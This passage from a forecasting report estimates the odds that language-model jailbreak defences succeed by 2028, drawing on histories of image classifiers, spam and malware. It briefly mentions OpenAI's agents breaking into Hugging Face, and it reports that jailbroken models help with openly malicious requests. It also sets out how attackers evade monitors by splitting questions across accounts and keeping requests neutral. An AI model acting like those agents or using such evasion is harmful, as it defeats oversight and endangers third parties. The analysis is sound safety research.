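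Gleave qualifies this optimism. FAR.AI still finds universal jailbreaks in the leading models, typically after weeks of work, and Gleave doubts that current safeguards would stop a government or a rich criminal gang. Work with both harmful and legitimate uses is a harder problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because the closed models refused to help. If developers allow such work, some attackers will get help too, and the harm will depend on how quickly potential victims patch their systems. Gleave has heard of hospitals that take more than a year to do so.

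The argument also fails for open-weight models, because their users can switch off every outside monitor. FAR.AI tests each leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. Gleave's preferred remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight model gpt-oss. An attacker could put the knowledge back by training on the missing material, but that would cost much more than removing refusals.

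### Does the failure on images carry over?

Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make progress on small, precisely defined problems, they have little hope of solving the broader problem of language model security. In the talk, Carlini advised the audience not to choose a problem that contains the whole adversarial example problem, because they would lose.

A single filter does face that problem, in a harder form, because it has to classify whatever an attacker writes, with no limit on the changes. A model deciding whether to refuse faces the same problem. The record on images therefore applies to each of these defences separately, and the failure of all twelve language model defences in the 2025 study is consistent with that record.

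A hosted service can succeed without making any one filter unbreakable. Suppose a team needs three weeks to find a universal jailbreak, the developer blocks it after one week of use, and the team then starts again. The team has a working jailbreak a quarter of the time (1/(3 + 1)). If the developer takes nine weeks to block it, the share rises to three-quarters. The developer can lower this share by making jailbreaks harder to find or by blocking them faster. The image test allows no repairs, and attackers need only minutes to succeed.

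Rando and colleagues anticipate this objection. They grant that layered safeguards have clearly protected users, but warn that complex and secret systems prevent rigorous testing. Their warning is a good reason to distrust a company's own estimate of how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks can be found quickly.

Other features of the image contest also make its failure less telling. Carlini said of the cat and guacamole example, "This is not a real threat", and without a real threat companies had little reason to spend money on a solution. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, share the pessimists' view of the past decade but blame much of the failure on researchers' priorities. They argue that researchers chased better scores and neglected rigorous, standardised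 evaluation, so they kept producing makeshift defences that failed later tests. Language model research could repeat that mistake, but a company whose product might be banned has a stronger reason to avoid it.

The pessimists' point about evaluation is harder to answer. Email providers learn from millions of complaints whether their filters work, and researchers could measure what spammers earned. A developer guarding against biological weapons may see no serious attempt for years. Seeing none could mean that the safeguards deterred attackers, that nobody tried, or that someone succeeded unnoticed.

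### Does a long task protect against short questions?

The protection Gleave describes grows with the length of the task. Suppose a monitor has a 2% chance of detecting a problem in each answer. An attacker who needs one answer has a 98% chance of going undetected, while one who needs 200 has less than a 2% chance (0.98²⁰⁰).

The attacker can reduce the risk by spreading the 200 questions over 20 accounts. Each account then has about an 82% chance of getting through its ten questions, so the attacker will lose about four accounts on average. With a $500 deposit on each account, those losses would cost no more than about $1,800, which won't deter a determined group. A monitor that could link the accounts would restore much of the protection.

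The calculation also assumes that the monitor has an independent chance to notice the harm in each answer. If a jailbreak hides the harm in the same way each time, a monitor that misses it once may miss it 200 times. Researchers at FAR.AI found a comparable weakness in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. They trained an attacking program with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of their games. KataGo had a whole game to recover and looked ahead before each move, but it evaluated the positions with the same flawed network. Monitors that use a model's internal activity could similarly share the model's blind spots.

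FAR.AI's leaderboard tests give another reason not to rely on the model's own judgement. Some questions stated a wish to kill people, while others asked for the same kind of technical help without giving a reason. Without a jailbreak, the models refused essentially all the openly malicious questions. Once jailbroken, they answered the malicious questions almost as readily as the ones that gave no reason. A model can therefore detect a harmful aim and still help, so the length of a task gives the most protection when a separate monitor is watching.

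Attackers can also keep their requests short and neutral. Graham expected good filters to leave spammers with little more than a brief note and a link, which would attract few buyers and which a filter could still catch by its link. A jailbreaker can ask a narrow technical question that reveals nothing about its purpose. This approach also limits the attacker, who must know what to ask and how to combine the answers. That may stop a novice, but it hardly hinders an expert who is missing one step.

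In cybersecurity, one answer may be enough for an attacker, for instance if it identifies an unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic called the jailbreak behind the US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison about the related model Claude Mythos (Willison, 2026). Gleave's argument therefore applies better to a novice's long biology project than to an expert's single question about software.

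### How much weight should each history get?

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies takes a position between Carlini's and Gleave's. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it has tested but has seen progress where companies invested in safeguards. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Each time defenders improved, the team developed more sophisticated attacks, and Davies expects this to continue. This account most resembles the history of malware, in which steady investment contained common attacks while skilled attackers kept finding ways through.

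The weights below show how much each history should count when estimating whether hosted language models will reach a given state. They are judgements based on the comparison above, and each row adds up to 100%.

| End state | Image classifiers | Spam | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 2. Failure within a budget | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 3. Rarity through cost | 10% | 40% | 50% |
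| 4. No lasting gain | 25% | 15% | 60% |

Image classifiers get most of the weight in the first row because they are the only one of the three systems with a large body of robustness proofs. Email providers never relied on proofs. Malware gets some weight because Cohen's impossibility result concerns attackers who can write any program, which is closer to writing free text than changing colours by 3% is.

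For state 2, the most thorough tests with expert attackers come from image classifiers, but those tests were always against fixed defences. Malware and phone security get nearly as much weight as image classifiers because they show what skilled attackers can do when vendors keep repairing their products. Spam gets little weight because few spammers put as much effort as these attackers into getting one message through.

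For state 3, the most relevant features are quick repair, control over access and the attacker's need for a working result. Hosted models share all three with spam filtering, at least in part. Malware still gets more weight because a single failure can be serious and some attackers choose their targets carefully. The image test gets only 10% of the weight because it doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes in practice.

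Malware has the largest weight for state 4 because its defenders made lasting gains against some attackers but not others in the same years. That makes it the best guide to when defenders' gains fade. The repeated failure of published image defences is a warning about relying on a single filter. Spam gets 15%, mainly because better filters have not made targeted phishing rare.

The weights should depend on the kind of model and request. For open-weight models, image classifiers should get most of the weight in every row, because the attacker has the model and the developer can't repair it. For requests about biological weapons to a hosted model, spam's 40% in the third row is probably too high, because email providers could call spam solved while still missing some messages every day. A forecaster who thinks one serious failure would be too many should move most of that 40% to malware.

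## What probabilities does the record support?

A forecaster can turn the weights given to image classifiers, spam and malware into probabilities, but should first check how earlier predictions turned out. People have tended to overestimate defences and, in recent years, to underestimate AI in general.

### How did past forecasts fare?

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a forecasting contest with $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks. Participants predicted the best score on each benchmark in June of each of the next four years. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

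| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robust accuracy was the only score to fall short of the forecast. RobustBench lists a score of 66.6% from 2021, so the record may not have improved during the forecast period. Networks passed 70.4% in 2023, about a year later than forecast. The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals.

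This evidence covers one benchmark over less than a year, and the incentives were weak, with payouts averaging about $80 per participant per benchmark. It justifies a modest correction. Defences may reach the level forecasters expect, but later than they expect.

The next round has no robustness result, because *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored only MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecasts did about as well as those of the public platform Metaculus and better than those of AI experts, who in turn beat superforecasters (people with a strong record on general questions). Steinhardt thinks practice explains much of the advantage over the experts, since most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

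Bill Gates's forecast about spam was also too early, and it was vague. "Two years from now, spam will be solved," he told an audience at Davos in January 2004, according to CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*. One proposed method was a puzzle that a computer could easily solve for a few messages but not for millions. In the long run, Gates expected the dominant method to be charging senders for messages that recipients didn't want. In November 2004 he again hoped to have spam under control within two years, according to Virus Bulletin's *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004).

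Two years after Davos, neither payments nor checks on senders' identities had made much progress. Spam had fallen from 77% of email in 2004 to 68% in 2005. Two security specialists quoted in CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* said the forecast had failed, but an independent analyst said spam had been solved, because filters had made it manageable. A Microsoft spokesman quoted in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* had predicted only that spam would fall to "a very manageable level". According to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, Microsoft later reported that spam made up 97% of all email, though that figure includes messages that filters stop.

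For users of large email providers, Gates was roughly right that spam would be solved, but he was wrong about when and how. This is a reason to expect success against jailbreaks, but later than predicted, and to agree beforehand on what counts as success.

Nobody can score FAR.AI's 2023 estimates yet, because they depend on when transformative AI arrives. FAR.AI gave a 45% chance of a solution after that point, more than twice its chance of one before. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicted that robustness would receive far more money once much of the economy depended on AI, and that AI would make the research cheaper. It drew a comparison with cryptography, where the Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its 2001 successor was still considered secure in practice when the essay appeared. A mathematical advance could still break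 that successor.

The essay also describes a permanent balance between attack and defence as plausible, because advances in machine learning tend to help both. Its estimates support low probabilities for the next few years and higher ones later. They deserve only a little weight in forecasts about hosted models, because they cover a much wider problem and Gleave has since become more optimistic about defence.

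Most recent forecasts about AI in general have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

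Some forecasts were too high. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of that year, but the result was 81%. A 2021 review of 64 resolved questions about AI, cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

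None of Todd's main examples measures resistance to attack. Faster progress gives developers better monitors, but it also gives attackers better tools. Todd's findings therefore justify widening the range of a jailbreak forecast but give little reason to move its central estimate.

### Five questions for the end of 2028

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates. All five questions close on 31 December 2028, about two years away. A longer horizon would be riskier because the relationship between short-term and medium-term accuracy is still uncertain. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to learn about that relationship, among other things, from questions that close in 2030.

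A leading closed model is one that runs on its developer's servers and ranks among the ten most capable models on a public index.

1. A leading closed model goes a year without outside experts finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The experts must spend at least 1,000 hours in total and use adaptive attacks. A jailbreak counts if it gets useful answers to at least three-quarters of a list of requests fixed beforehand.
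2. The most capable public models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all pass FAR.AI's July 2026 test, with the original attack components, requests and scoring. A single universal jailbreak among the 1,500 attacks means failure.
3. Researchers publish a certificate that covers rewording. It must apply to an open-ended chatbot, protect at least half of a standard set of harmful requests and leave at least 90% of harmless ones answered. People must agree with its definition of "same meaning" in at least 95% of cases.
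4. An open-weight model resists the removal of its safeguards. Outside experts with $100,000 and three months must fail to raise its score on questions about biological weapons to that of a comparable unguarded model. The model may be no more than a year behind the best closed one in general ability.
5. Finding a universal jailbreak costs at least $20,000 on leading closed models from at least two developers. The cost includes computing and expert time at $200 an hour. Biology and cybersecurity count as separate questions.

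Each question resolves as No if nobody runs the test and publishes the result. Otherwise, an untested model would look the same as an unbreakable one. For the first question, the year of testing must begin by the start of 2028, so the model needs to be available within about 13 months.

The three-quarters rule is crude because a jailbreak that gets three-quarters of the answers may still help very little if the missing quarter contains the hardest steps. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed severity scale, described by Ferreira, would be a better basis because it accounts for how much capability the attacker gains. But the scale is new, and nobody knows yet how consistently different assessors will apply it.

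### The biology question, step by step

The first question is whether a model can reach state 2, in which the best attackers fail within a large fixed budget. For this question, the history of image classifiers gets 50% of the weight, spam 10% and malware 40%. The forecast also requires a probability of success for each history.

For image classifiers, the count of 44 published defences gives a probability of 6.5%. The estimate for spam is 5%, because a persistent spammer always gets a few messages through, but this contest might differ in some unexpected way.

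Malware is harder to summarise because the results differ between ordinary computers and iPhones. Skilled attackers still get past detectors on ordinary computers at modest cost. But in 2019, 12 years after the iPhone went on sale, a buyer was offering up to $3 million for a way into one. That suggests that $200,000, enough for a thousand hours of expert time at $200 an hour, would usually have been too little.

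One success in two cases gives 50% by the rule of succession. At the end of 2028, public chatbots will have existed for only about six years, half as long as the iPhone had in 2019, so the estimate for malware is half of that, or 25%. The starting probability is then

0.5 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13.75%.

The next three steps multiply the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which start at 0.16. A step doubles the odds when its evidence is twice as likely if the answer will be Yes as if it will be No.

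Recent costs are the main reason to raise the estimate. In Anthropic's tests of its newest filters, an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version revealed one weakness serious enough to count here. If 1,736 hours is the average search time and the chance of success stays constant, the probability that 1,000 hours will find nothing is

e^(−1000/1736) ≈ 56%.

But the best specialists are probably much faster than the average participant in those tests. If they work five times as fast, the probability falls to 6%. The UK AI Security Institute has also found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The evidence for a Yes is therefore encouraging but mixed. Doubling the odds seems reasonable, which raises the probability to 24%.

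The evidence on scaling lowers the probability. In FAR.AI's experiments on a spam task, the compute attackers needed grew more slowly than the compute defenders used. General ability doesn't help much either, since Davies reports that it explains only about 10% of the differences in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). This is almost exactly the figure from the prompt injection contest that the Institute helped to run, so the two results may not be independent. Developers can still outspend most attackers, so the reduction is small. Multiplying the odds by 0.8 gives a probability of 20%.

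Past forecasts suggest lowering the probability further. A one-year delay, like the one on CIFAR-10, would use up nearly all the time left for releasing a suitable model. One benchmark reached late and one famously wrong forecast about spam are weak evidence of another delay, so the odds are multiplied by 0.7, which lowers the probability to 15%.

The last step accounts for the chance that no qualifying test takes place. A thousand expert hours cost a lot, and a developer may not agree to publish the results. With a 70% chance that someone runs the test on a model strong enough to pass it and publishes the result, the final estimate is 11%.

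| Step | Change | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted histories | | 14% |
| Recent cost of jailbreaks | Odds × 2 | 24% |
| Scaling | Odds × 0.8 | 20% |
| Past forecast errors | Odds × 0.7 | 15% |
| Test takes place and is published | Probability × 0.7 | 11% |

These multipliers are judgements. A pessimist might start at 7%, multiply the odds by 1.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and put the chance of a published test at 50%, which gives about 2%. An optimist might start at 25%, use multipliers of 3, 1 and 0.9, and put the chance of a published test at 90%, which gives 43%. Few people would be at the same extreme on all five inputs, so a range of 4–25% seems fair.

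### The other four questions

| Question | Probability | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Four developers pass FAR.AI's July 2026 test | 45% | 20–70% | Good defences are public, but all four companies have to use them |
| 3. A certificate covers rewording | 2% | 0.5–6% | Nobody has a workable formal definition of "same meaning" |
| 4. An open-weight model resists removal of its safeguards | 6% | 2–15% | Attackers can retrain the model on whatever its developer left out |
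| 5. A jailbreak costs at least $20,000, biology | 55% | 30–75% | The best-defended models already take weeks of work |
| 5. A jailbreak costs at least $20,000, cybersecurity | 20% | 8–40% | Specialists needed only hours in 2026 |

FAR.AI's test is the easiest of these for a determined developer to pass, because the attacks stay the same. The 2023 essay said it would be surprising if the systems of 2040 were vulnerable to attacks from 2020, but that they might well be vulnerable to newer ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes every weakness it reports as fixable with defences that other developers already use. It says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, so two years should be enough for the other companies.

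Fixing the weaknesses that random search finds should also help against expert-guided attacks. Timm and colleagues found that the two kinds of attack tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten tested. Expertise made attacks on these weak points more effective but didn't reveal different ones.

The requirement is difficult to meet because all four companies have to pass at once. If the chance of passing is 95% each for Anthropic and OpenAI, 80% for Google and 60% for SpaceXAI, and their results are independent, there is a 43% chance that all four pass. Google's figure is lower than the first two because of its record so far. In Gray Swan's November 2026 results, a single attempt on biological weapons had a 6.2% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon, about twice the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. SpaceXAI's figure is the lowest because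 random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on the model before it.

The companies' results won't be fully independent. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its minimum standard when they buy AI services, which would push every supplier to meet it. This dependence raises the estimate slightly, to 45%. Even if all four companies passed, that would be little evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks.

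The certificate question gets the lowest probability. Before anyone can prove that a chatbot will refuse every rewording of a request, they have to define which sentences count as rewordings. A paper could let another language model decide, but then an attacker could look for sentences that this model misjudges. The rule that people must agree with the definition is meant to exclude proofs that rely on a model's judgment. Still, AI has unexpectedly become extremely good at mathematics, which is a good reason not to put the probability much below 2%.

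For open-weight models, the best prospect is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Gleave prefers. Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena* describes research in which simple data filters reduced hazardous capabilities. An attacker with $100,000 would then have to find good material to retrain the model on, which may be hard in some parts of biology.

A developer would also have to want this protection. According to *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek left a known public jailbreak unblocked, so it seems unlikely to spend money on filtering its training data. Another open-weight developer might, but its model would also have to be no more than a year behind the best closed one.

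The cost questions correspond to state 3, rarity through cost. The weights for that state are 10% for image classifiers, 40% for spam and 50% for malware. Bulk spam reached the state but targeted phishing didn't, so spam gets an 80% chance of success. Malware gets 50%, because defenders contained common programs but not skilled intruders, and image classifiers get 10%. The weighted result is

0.1 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 58%.

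For biology, the current evidence is close to the threshold. Gleave says FAR.AI typically needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the leading models. Three weeks of one expert's time, at 40 hours a week, would cost $24,000. The requirement for two developers and published results lowers the estimate, and the safeguards already in place raise it, leaving it at 55%.

In cybersecurity, the cost of a jailbreak is much further from $20,000. The UK AI Security Institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 cost about $1,200 by the same calculation. Todd attributes some past errors to treating a rise in a benchmark score from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, which is a doubling. Going from $1,200 to $20,000 takes about four doublings, or one every six months until the deadline. That is possible, and the Institute's testers had inside information that might not be available in a different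 test. But developers can't simply copy the wide safety margins they use in biology, so the estimate is well below the weighted 58%.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The table recalculates the first question, on biological weapons, with different assumptions and everything else unchanged.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| Estimate above | 11% |
| All weight on image classifiers | 5% |
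| All weight on spam | 4% |
| All weight on malware | 19% |
| Usual weights, but leaving phones out of the malware history | 4% |
| AI takes over robustness research and mainly helps defenders | 24% |
| AI takes over robustness research and mainly helps attackers | 4% |

Including phones affects the final estimate more than most changes to the weights do. Without them, the probability for malware falls from 25% to 5%, and the final estimate falls by more than half. A critic could argue for excluding phones because phone makers control which software can run, while a chatbot has to accept any text. An argument for including them is that AI companies control the whole service and can change its filters within hours.

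The weights also matter for the cost of biological jailbreaks, where moving spam's 40% weight to malware lowers the weighted result from 58% to 46%. They matter little for FAR.AI's test, where the result depends mostly on whether two companies adopt existing defences.

The last two rows of the table assume that by the end of 2027, AI systems do most of the work of designing and testing safeguards. Developers could then run millions of attacks on a new model before release, with full access to its internals, and train its filters on the attacks that worked. Attackers would have better tools too, like the improved attacks that AI agents developed in *Claudini*.

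The table assumes that AI research would triple the odds of success if it favoured defenders and divide them by three if it favoured attackers. If both were equally likely, the average would be 14%, slightly above the original 11%, because a low probability has more room to rise than to fall. If AI research were twice as likely to favour attackers as defenders, the average would stay at 11%.

There is some reason to lean towards attackers on this question, because it limits the experts' hours but not how much work AI does for them. An expert who directs a hundred agents can try far more attacks in an hour than one who works alone, so the test will become harder to pass even if safeguards stay equally strong.

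The other estimates would change differently. The chance that all four developers pass FAR.AI's fixed test might rise to about 60%, because AI could produce training examples from the known attack components very cheaply. The chance of a certificate for rewording might rise from 2% to 4%, though defining meaning would still be the main obstacle. For open-weight models, the estimate might fall from 6% to 4%, because AI could help an attacker reconstruct the missing training material. The chance that a cyber jailbreak costs at least $20,000 could rise or fall, but the range would have to be wider, perhaps 5–50%, because automated attacks could replace most of the expert time that makes up the cost today.
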